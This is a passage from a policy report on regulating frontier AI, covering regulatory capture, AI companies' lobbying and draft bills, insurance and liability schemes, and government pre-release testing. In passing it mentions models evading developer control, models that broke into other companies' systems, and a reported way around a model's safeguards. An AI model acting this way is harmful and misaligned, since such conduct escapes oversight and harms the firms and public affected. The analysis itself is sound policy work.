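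A joint body also tends to consider only the industry's losses, so the developers on its board would vote against some precautions whose benefits to society exceed their cost. Independent directors could outvote them if they had a majority, as the SEC requires at FINRA. Otherwise the supervising agency would have to impose those precautions itself, and it would need enough of its own experts to know that the developers were wrong.

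## How could regulatory capture happen, and who would gain?

An agency without its own experts has to learn about an industry from the companies it regulates, which gives those companies a chance to influence its decisions. Economists and political scientists have proposed several explanations of how this happens, some of which don't require corruption.

### How an industry can steer its regulator

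The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and get it designed and run for their own benefit. A government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors, and the industry offers politicians votes and money in return. One of Stigler's examples was the board that licensed American airlines, which had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

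Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why the public often fails to resist. Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a proposed rule would make five firms like the hypothetical one take the $200 million precaution that halves their risk. Each firm would be $150 million a year worse off, because the precaution is worth only $50 million to it. The public would avoid about $2.5 billion a year in expected harm, but that is only about $7 per American. Each firm could therefore profitably spend millions fighting the rule, but hardly anyone else would have enough at stake to spend time defending it.

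Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) added hidden information. In their theory, a legislature relies on an agency to find out what a company can do, and the company gains if the agency keeps quiet. Suppose the company tells the legislature that the precaution costs $600 million, more than its $500 million benefit to society. If the agency reports that the true cost is $200 million, the legislature will require the precaution. The company would therefore pay up to $150 million a year for the agency's silence, perhaps by giving former agency officials well-paid jobs. The company has more power when the legislature can find out less for itself.

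The legal scholar James Kwak described a subtler route, which he called cultural capture. Officials may adopt an industry's worldview because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially. Such an official would sincerely believe the industry was right.

All of these could happen with frontier AI. Officials need expertise that few people outside the industry have, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that the companies supplying it have interests of their own. Other groups may also try to influence the regulator. Ball expects AI to threaten the incomes of lawyers, teachers and health workers, among others, who could press for rules that protect their jobs.

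### What would prove it?

Any of these theories can make an ordinary disagreement about policy look like capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. state what the public interest requires, in a form that others can challenge;
2. show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest; and
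3. show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still helps but less than it should. Proof of weak capture is a reason to repair the regulation rather than abolish it.

The first step is especially difficult for a rare catastrophe. If the firm's risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the precaution is worth $500 million to society, so a regulator that lets the firm skip it has failed the public. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the precaution is worth only $50 million, and the regulator is right to let the firm skip it. Honest people who disagree about the probability will therefore also disagree about whether capture has occurred.

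### Weak rules and rules that keep out rivals

Critics use "regulatory capture" for two outcomes that call for opposite remedies:

| | Rules too weak to protect the public | Rules so costly that they keep out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| How an incumbent gains | It avoids paying for precautions | It faces less competition |
| Who loses | People whom an accident would harm | Customers and potential competitors |
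| What outsiders notice | Often nothing until an accident | High prices and few new companies |
| Usual remedy | Stricter rules | Cheaper rules, or none |

A single rule can keep out competitors and demand little safety if it is expensive to follow but doesn't require effective precautions. Suppose Congress is considering a yearly audit that costs $20 million and checks only paperwork. The cost would deter a start-up that would otherwise take $60 million a year of profit from an established developer, so the developer would gain $40 million a year from the audit. A strict rule requiring the $200 million precaution would also deter the start-up, but it would leave the developer $90 million worse off. The developer would therefore prefer the paper audit to a strict rule or no rule, and could truthfully say that it supported regulation. The public would probably notice the lack of competition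 before the lack of safety, because the country would be likely to go ten years without a catastrophe under either rule.

Sincere campaigners can help a self-interested company get such a rule. The economist Bruce Yandle compared this to an alliance of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited by selling alcohol illegally. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It suggests that these developers want protection from intense competition, in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead. This motive is plausible, but the same competition could also make them want weaker rules so they can move faster.

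### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked people who had watched the industry at work. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two researchers then independently sorted the answers. The most common were:

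| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby through meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Fund research and supply computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withhold facts about models, or release flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and engineers |
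| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsor articles and events |

Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet made enough money from AI to be seeking protection, though that reason has weakened since 2024. The other thought the billion-dollar cost of training a model was already a much larger barrier for start-ups.

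Most of the experts also did not think American AI policy was already captured. The counts show in how many interviews a channel came up, not how well it works, and the researchers did not choose the experts at random. The study also predates the state laws and the disputes of 2026. Still, it is useful evidence that capture can happen without a bribe or even a lobbyist. Some experts counted the developers' voluntary safety policies as agenda-setting, because legislators may start from whatever the companies already do.

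The study gives only a few suggestive examples of people moving from government to industry. Cédric O, a former French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from European rules, which would have helped the company. In the United States, a top aide to Senate leader Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Neither case shows that the move changed a law. One expert expected more such moves once regulation arrived, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote the first rules.

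Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that from July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

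These sums are small compared with what a law could cost. A firm that would lose $150 million a year under a strict rule could justify spending $2 million to cut the rule's chance of passing by two percentage points. But the companies don't all want the same laws. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms*, says Anthropic focuses on export controls and safety standards, and OpenAI on copyright, energy and infrastructure.

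The division is clearest in elections. In the 2026 midterms, the Public First network spent over $63 million on candidates who favour stricter AI rules, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on candidates who favour lighter ones, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of the $80 million Public First's political arm had raised came from Anthropic, and that Leading the Future's donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

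Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The most expensive contest was a New York primary involving Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports that Leading the Future's side spent $8.3 million against Bores and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million in support. Bores lost, 35% to 39%, despite the larger budget, but nobody knows how either side would have done without the money.

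### Has lobbying stopped a federal law?

Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI safety, and one could argue that this is capture by omission. In a survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development. The industry has clearly spent money on lobbying, some of it to prevent strict rules.

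There is no proof that the lobbying is why no law passed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that when two members of Congress released a draft in June, groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. Without the companies' opposition, the draft would still have faced opposition from civil society and labour groups.

Opponents of a law have an advantage because a bill must get through the House, the Senate and the president. If a bill has a 70% chance at each stage, its overall chance is 34%. An opponent can halve that by cutting the chance at any one stage to 35%. To double it, supporters would have to raise the chance at all three stages to about 88%. An industry that wants no law can therefore succeed with much less influence than one that wants a particular law, and it leaves less evidence because there is no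 text to examine.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues consider capture far more advanced than Wei's experts did. They identified 27 patterns of corporate influence from news coverage of major AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* explains that many of these patterns resemble the methods of tobacco and oil companies. The catalogue is good evidence that companies try to influence policy, which is the third step of Carpenter and Moss's test, but it doesn't establish the second step, that policy shifted as a result.

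### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft bill of its own. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and hire independent evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out when the government could intervene:

- The model must pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.
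- The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
- The Department of Commerce must persuade a federal judge to suspend the model. No other federal agency may do so.

The word "imminent" matters most for a tail risk. A judge would probably not call the hypothetical firm's 1 in 1,000 yearly risk imminent, so the government could not stop the firm even though its expected harm is $1 billion a year.

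The evaluators would register with the government but would not need a licence, and developers would pay them directly. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects readers' reactions to the draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other leading developers had proposed, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important respects. He expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does, partly because it would limit state courts' power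 to stop a dangerous model. Bores pointed out that in June Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, and that this bill was weaker than those proposals.

Anthropic clearly acted to influence the law, but its intent is disputed. Mowshowitz thinks the company was protecting its business. Bullock offers a kinder explanation, that Anthropic may not trust the president with an emergency power to shut down models. It has some reason for distrust, because in June the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users of its two most advanced models. Anthropic says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons, according to *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so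 it blocked everyone.

Distrust of the president could explain why Anthropic wants a judge to approve any shutdown, but not why the bill would weaken the states, which could act when a president would not. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, on why the bill limits the states. He said some members of Congress won't support an AI law unless it limits regulation somewhere, so a bill that left every state rule in place might never pass. He also said Anthropic would revise the draft to leave states a larger role, including in setting standards for evaluators.

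This does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because Congress has not adopted the bill and policy has not changed. It is better described as an attempt to get a weaker law than the alternatives. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, critics would have a fairly strong case for calling it capture, since they could compare it with the state laws it replaced.

### Sacks and Amodei

In October 2025, after Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, David Sacks accused it of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that hurt start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026. In August 2026 he attacked proposals for an industry body under government supervision, saying it would be a "DMV for AI", after the offices where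 Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

The dispute grew in September, when Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down together, with the government's help. Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field and could slow down whenever they liked. He would support them if they did, but if they insisted on getting their preferred regulations first, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", he wrote in a post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

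*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article on the same conservative site, Townhall, makes the fullest case for Sacks's view. A large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit more easily than a start-up can. Amodei also wanted the government to help competitors discuss their pace, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid, and did not mention making developers liable for harm. The article adds that open models, such as Meta's, were only about four months behind the best closed ones, so rules that slowed open models would protect the leaders.

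Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed a law with five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, summarises several of them. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, the government could block training as well as release, and the law would limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. These powers are much stronger than those in the bill Anthropic had circulated. A company that wanted only weak rules would have little reason to propose such powers, but they might appeal to one that wanted to keep out rivals.

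Whether the plan would protect Anthropic depends on which developers it slows. A speed limit on every developer would keep them in their current order, which benefits whoever is ahead. If the limit applied only to models above a certain level of ability, it would slow the leaders first and let the others catch up.

Sacks's own test now gives some support to Amodei. Anthropic says it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it has paused the general release of new advanced models without waiting for a law. Six weeks is short, and a company can sincerely want safety while also hoping to gain from regulation. But a company that slows down alone gives competitors an opening, so it is hard to explain the slowdown as a way of keeping them out.

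The charge also fails the second step, since no federal law has adopted the plan. It deserves more weight as a warning about what such a law might do. Wei and colleagues observe that accusations of capture often come from companies and investors with interests of their own. Sacks is an investor, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

### Certifiers as gatekeepers

A law that requires certification gives power to whoever holds a licence to certify. Suppose three organisations have licences and each can assess two developers at a time. Six established developers could keep all three busy, and a seventh would have to wait to release its model even if it was safe. The certifiers might also ask the government to make new licences harder to get. They could argue that this protects standards, which would sometimes be true.

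Bova and colleagues argue that a market with many certifiers and overlapping duties would resist capture better than a single regulator, though they don't model this. Hadfield and Clark add that several certifiers would give the government several sources of information, but warn that certifiers could help their clients cheat on the government's goals. Frontier AI may also have too few certifiers to get the benefits of competition.

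Some critics worry more about what the certifiers believe. Many AI evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and probability to do the most good. Many people in the movement fear that AI could cause human extinction. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials distrusted evaluators because of these ties, and that Sacks dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

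Shared beliefs can affect a verdict, especially when the danger is rare. If tests can't establish whether a model's yearly risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, a certifier's prior opinion may decide the result. This could make certifiers too strict as easily as too lenient. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, it would be capture only if a company deliberately exploited those beliefs, because otherwise the industry would not have caused the error.

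Kalkar and colleagues suggest two protections. Certifiers should not decide which risks the law covers, so that a group with unusual fears cannot write them into the rules. Certifiers should also have to pass independent proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do, since experts can be biased without knowing it. A government could go further by licensing organisations that disagree about AI and having two of them review the hardest cases.

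Politicians might also steer the regulator. Sacks predicts that a federal AI department would hold back models until their developers dealt with officials' complaints about "disinformation". This is speculation, since no such department exists, but the June order against Anthropic shows that a government can already take a model off the market with little public explanation. A future government could use that power against a company it disliked. A narrow legal definition of the danger and quick court appeals would help prevent this. But if the definition is too narrow, the regulator can't act against a tail risk, which is the main weakness of Anthropic's bill.

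### Would it be safer to have no regulator?

R Street concludes that private arrangements would be less vulnerable to capture because competing private rule-makers would lose business if people stopped trusting them. It cites credit rating agencies as an example of this incentive, but those agencies stayed dominant even after their inflated ratings failed. Wei and colleagues warn that companies can capture private auditors and standards bodies in much the same ways as they can capture governments.

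Private rules may also make a government easier to fool. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, argues in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that if private bodies govern AI, officials have less reason to understand the technology or stay in touch with experts. Laffont and Tirole's reasoning implies that this ignorance would give the companies more power if the government ever had to step in.

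Jack Clark of Anthropic responded to the charge about start-ups by saying that simple rules with thresholds could protect them. Thresholds largely do this. If the $20 million audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a small company pays nothing. But a company just above the threshold would pay 4% of its revenue, while one with $50 billion would pay 0.04%, so the rule could still hold back the challengers most likely to catch up. A threshold can also be too high. Some of Wei's experts said that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in Europe's AI law so that fewer models would count as advanced.

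A company's support for a rule doesn't make the rule bad. A careful developer may want its rivals to take the same precautions, which would also benefit the public. Wei and colleagues would not call it capture if companies persuaded a government to adopt a policy that helped the public. Companies can also oppose a rule because it is badly designed, so their opposition doesn't show that the rule is good. A better check is to ask what the rule would require of its supporters that they don't already do. One of Wei's experts suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that only their competitors have to change.

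### Which safeguards would help?

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before deciding. Some scholars fear that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 2,664 comments about possible federal AI rules. For comments of the same length, governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

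So the public comments don't look like an attempt by companies to overwhelm officials with evidence. But companies can also make their case in private meetings, so they may not need to. Tran and colleagues measured what people submitted, not whether it changed any rules, and they cite earlier research finding that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. Comments also arrive after somebody has written the first draft, and one of Wei's experts thought the earlier stage was probably the most important. Publishing the drafts that companies give to legislators, along with records of their meetings, would let others respond in time, though most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough by itself.

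Rival experts deal more directly with hidden information. If the agency employs engineers who can estimate the cost of a precaution, and universities can check their work, a company gains less by exaggerating that cost. Wei and colleagues recommend more public money for technical staff in government, and independent funding for academics and auditors. A government could also pay a public advocate to argue for the people at risk, who each have too little at stake to hire a lobbyist. The advocate would still need access to the companies' evidence, and expertise is scarce. Academics who depend on a developer for computing power may not be much more independent than the developer's own staff.

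Cooling-off periods stop officials from moving straight into jobs with the companies they regulated. American law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, but it generally lets them work for a company and advise its lobbyists. A longer and broader ban would make it harder for companies to reward a friendly regulator, but it would also deter some of the experts the agency needs. If a specialist could earn $1 million a year at a developer and $200,000 in government, two more years away from the industry would cost the specialist about $1.6 million. An agency could reduce this problem by paying its specialists more and applying the strictest limits only to those who decide individual companies' cases.

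## Would insurers, courts or government reviewers do better?

A certifier that passes a dangerous AI developer will probably never be penalized for the mistake, because the catastrophe will probably not happen while anyone remembers the certificate. An insurer might have more to lose, since it pays when its client causes harm. A court can make the developer pay, and a law could make its competitors pay too. Government reviewers have none of their own money at stake, but they may be able to stop a release before anyone gets hurt.

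### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which it could do without knowing which AI models are safe. Each insurer would assess its client's safety using its own specialists or an outside evaluator. It could base the premium on the computing power used in training, safety test results and how customers use the model, and charge more where evidence was limited. Developers could therefore save money by making their models easier to examine.

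A policy would cover the whole company for a year. The insurer would reassess the risk whenever there was a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the publication of a model's weights. Victims would keep their right to sue, which they would lose under a liability shield.

Insurers already sell cover for smaller AI failures, such as chatbot errors, and they insured satellite launches before there were records of satellite losses. But Weil doubts that developers would voluntarily buy cover for the largest disasters. A firm has little reason to insure against damages too large for it to pay.

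The weakness of the plan, as Weil acknowledges, is that insurers are themselves judgment-proof for extreme losses. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay up to $20 billion, Trout's estimate of the most cover one company can buy. The hypothetical firm has its usual 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and also a 1 in 50 chance of a $5 billion accident:

| | $5 billion accident | $1 trillion catastrophe |
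|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Insurer's expected payment per year | $100 million | $20 million |

The insurer has a strong incentive to estimate the smaller risk accurately, but it bears only 2% of the larger one. The $200 million precaution that halves the chance of catastrophe would save the insurer $10 million a year, so the insurer would not cut the premium by much more than that.

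Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also argues that most precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That argument is convincing for accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where the same failures could have let a more dangerous model escape, but less convincing for biological weapons. An insurer might receive no claims for smaller losses from a model that could help build one, so it would have little reason to demand better safeguards until somebody used the model that way.

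### When does insurance reduce harm?

Insurance can make a firm less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can make clients pay part of each loss, inspect them, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover them. Some insurers also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

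Whether insurers make these efforts depends on the client, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the firm's customers, because market pressure does least to prevent those. But insurers have underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

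Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful. Their 2025 article *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* draws its lessons from cybersecurity. Insurers have sold policies against hacking for more than twenty years, but for much of that time they relied on short questionnaires and had little good evidence about which precautions worked. Many required stronger protections only after ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, caused heavy losses around 2020. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers managing the response to an attack often discouraged investigators from writing detailed reports because opponents might use them in court. Insurers therefore learned less from each attack than they could have.

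AI resembles cybersecurity in that the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt to new defences. The comparison is especially discouraging for catastrophes, because an insurer can't wait until after heavy losses to learn which precautions to require. But an insurer of five AI developers could inspect each one closely, which a cyber insurer with thousands of small clients can't do.

Trout's recommended design takes advantage of that. The law would require only a few major developers to buy cover, and only for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. They would all use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they owned together, as nuclear operators do. The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, because it would then be insuring itself. Trout also thinks insurance works best when victims don't have to prove carelessness, or when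 the law directs all claims to one company.

Weil relies on competition to keep premiums accurate, while Trout wants a single insurer. Weil has the better argument for ordinary accidents, since an insurer that charges too little soon loses money. For a rare catastrophe, competition could favor the most optimistic insurer. An insurer that mistook the 1 in 1,000 risk for 1 in 10,000 could charge $2 million a year for the catastrophe cover instead of $20 million, win the client, and have a 97% chance of going thirty years without a claim.

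A single mutual, like any joint industry body, would consider only its members' losses. It could also keep out new competitors. If every frontier developer needed cover and only the mutual sold it, a start-up would need its rivals' permission to operate. The law would have to give rejected applicants the right to an independent appeal.

### Damages for near misses

Courts usually order a firm to compensate victims for the harm it has done, and they can add punitive damages to punish and deter bad conduct. Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages after a near miss, and set them high enough to make the developer bear the risk of the catastrophe it almost caused.

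The hypothetical firm ignores $900 billion of the harm in a catastrophe because it could never pay it. Suppose firms like this have 50 near misses for every catastrophe. A court could then charge for each near miss:

punitive damages = $900 billion × 1/50 = $18 billion

A firm with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe would have a near miss about once every 20 years, so it would expect to pay $900 million a year in punitive damages. The $100 million a year it expects to lose from the catastrophe itself brings the total to $1 billion, the full expected harm. If the $200 million precaution halved both the number of near misses and the chance of catastrophe, it would save the firm $500 million a year, so the firm would buy it.

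This approach requires a payment the firm can afford, rather than $1 trillion from a company worth $100 billion. Although the judge loses nothing by being wrong, the developer knows the most about its own models and now stands to lose enough to be careful.

Setting the amount would be difficult. If firms had 500 near misses for every catastrophe, the right charge would be $1.8 billion instead of $18 billion, and courts have no record of AI catastrophes to estimate the ratio from. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, that would suggest a limit of about $90 million, or 0.5% of the $18 billion charge. A legislature could create a civil penalty instead, but a developer would probably challenge that in court too.

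Large penalties would also give developers a reason to hide near misses. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, but they might have been less willing to disclose this if each disclosure could have cost $18 billion. The law would need a heavier penalty for concealment and good protection for whistleblowers.

Victims must also be able to bring a case. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Such laws would bring more near misses to court, whether or not judges awarded damages as large as Weil proposes.

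### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, all the other frontier developers should pay the rest. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers, in which the surviving companies help pay a failed insurer's policyholders.

The developer at fault would normally have to use up all its own money first, so that it couldn't rely on its rivals to rescue it. The other developers would each pay a share based on their estimated risk, using figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman suggests allowing exceptions where a developer's bankruptcy would make everyone less safe, for example because a reckless competitor might buy its technology.

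With five firms worth $100 billion each, victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe could recover up to $500 billion instead of $100 billion. Each firm would have an expected loss of $400 million a year from its four rivals' disasters, on top of $100 million from its own, so it would have good reason to watch them. Friedman expects the firms to share safety tools, agree on common precautions and hire outside auditors to check on one another. They would probably need an antitrust exemption to do this without legal risk.

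The $200 million precaution would be worth buying for the five firms together but not for any one alone, just as it would be if one disaster closed the whole industry. The firms would need an enforceable agreement, and shared liability gives them a reason to write one.

Friedman measures risk by computing power and revenue, which indicate a developer's size better than its carefulness, so a cautious large company might owe more than a reckless small one. The scheme could also bankrupt careful developers for a rival's mistake. Developers who expected a government rescue would have less reason to watch one another.

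Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts finding the first developer liable. The whole industry could therefore have an interest in defending whoever caused the disaster, or in lobbying beforehand for a liability shield.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear operators already share some of the cost of one another's accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and later amendments created the current arrangement, which has two layers:

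1. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of about 95 reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, paying no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year.

Together these provide a little over $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to that amount. Congress has promised to consider further compensation after a larger accident but has not guaranteed any.

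The act is a useful precedent because insurers agreed to cover reactors before any commercial reactor had melted down, and competitors came to accept a share of one another's liabilities. The insurers also paid about $71 million in compensation and legal costs after Three Mile Island.

But the limit on liability is also a subsidy, since the public bears the risk of any harm above it. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about 21.5 trillion yen, then nearly $190 billion, more than ten times the American fund. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth about $600,000 per reactor each year. That is a small part of the cost of running a reactor, but the estimate depends on the probability of a very large accident, which nobody can measure well.

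The shared contributions may also do less to encourage mutual inspection than supporters hope. If every other reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that triggered the full payment, an owner would expect to pay only about $1.6 million a year per reactor for those accidents. Nuclear operators probably support strict inspections mainly because they fear that an accident elsewhere would close their own plants.

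Copying the limit for AI would be a mistake if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. A $16 billion fund would cover 1.6% of a $1 trillion loss. For the hypothetical firm, a $16 billion limit would cut expected damages from $100 million a year to $16 million. Electric utilities in 1957 could argue that nobody would build reactors without protection from lawsuits, but AI developers have raised tens of billions of dollars without that protection.

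Weil also mentions the government's support for terrorism insurance, under which taxpayers share the largest losses and total payments are capped at $100 billion a year. A similar scheme for AI could compensate more victims. But it would give developers no extra reason to prevent a disaster unless the government charged them according to their risk.

### Voluntary testing by the government

Paying victims after a catastrophe is much worse than preventing it, and for the very largest disasters no court or insurer might be left to pay anyone. A government can instead examine a model before its release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, reproduced in White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up a voluntary version of this:

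- Agencies would develop a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers could give the government up to 30 days with such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

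The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing. As Just Security explains, the administration would have needed a new law or an existing legal power to impose it.

The government soon went further than voluntary testing. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Dario Amodei refused, arguing that the weakness was too narrow to justify withdrawing them. The Commerce Department then imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut off both models.

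White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June the government let about 100 approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after Anthropic blocked the reported weakness, but said it might reconsider. Around the same time, OpenAI, which had not planned to restrict its new GPT-5.6 models, limited them to customers approved by the White House.

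These events show that government reviewers can get a developer to do something that METR or an insurer could not, and that this power can be arbitrary. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had created compulsory licensing in practice, and that even the administration did not know what a company had to do to get approval. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the matter, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also calls the arrangement voluntary in name only.

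Agencies finished the testing framework in August but didn't publish it. *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the White House would not say what the tests measured or how it would report the results. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

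Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test of hacking ability could help a developer train its model to pass, or help attackers choose a tool. But the government could publish the procedure, the time limits and the grounds for appeal without revealing the test questions.

### A compulsory 30-day review

The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, describes how it would work:

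1. Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use.
2. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can take another 30 days if necessary.
3. The developer generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.
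4. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government. Clearances matter because NSA analysts may know about hostile governments' plans and secret weaknesses in American systems, so they can recognise dangers that a private evaluator would miss. Developers could also show them details that are too sensitive to publish.

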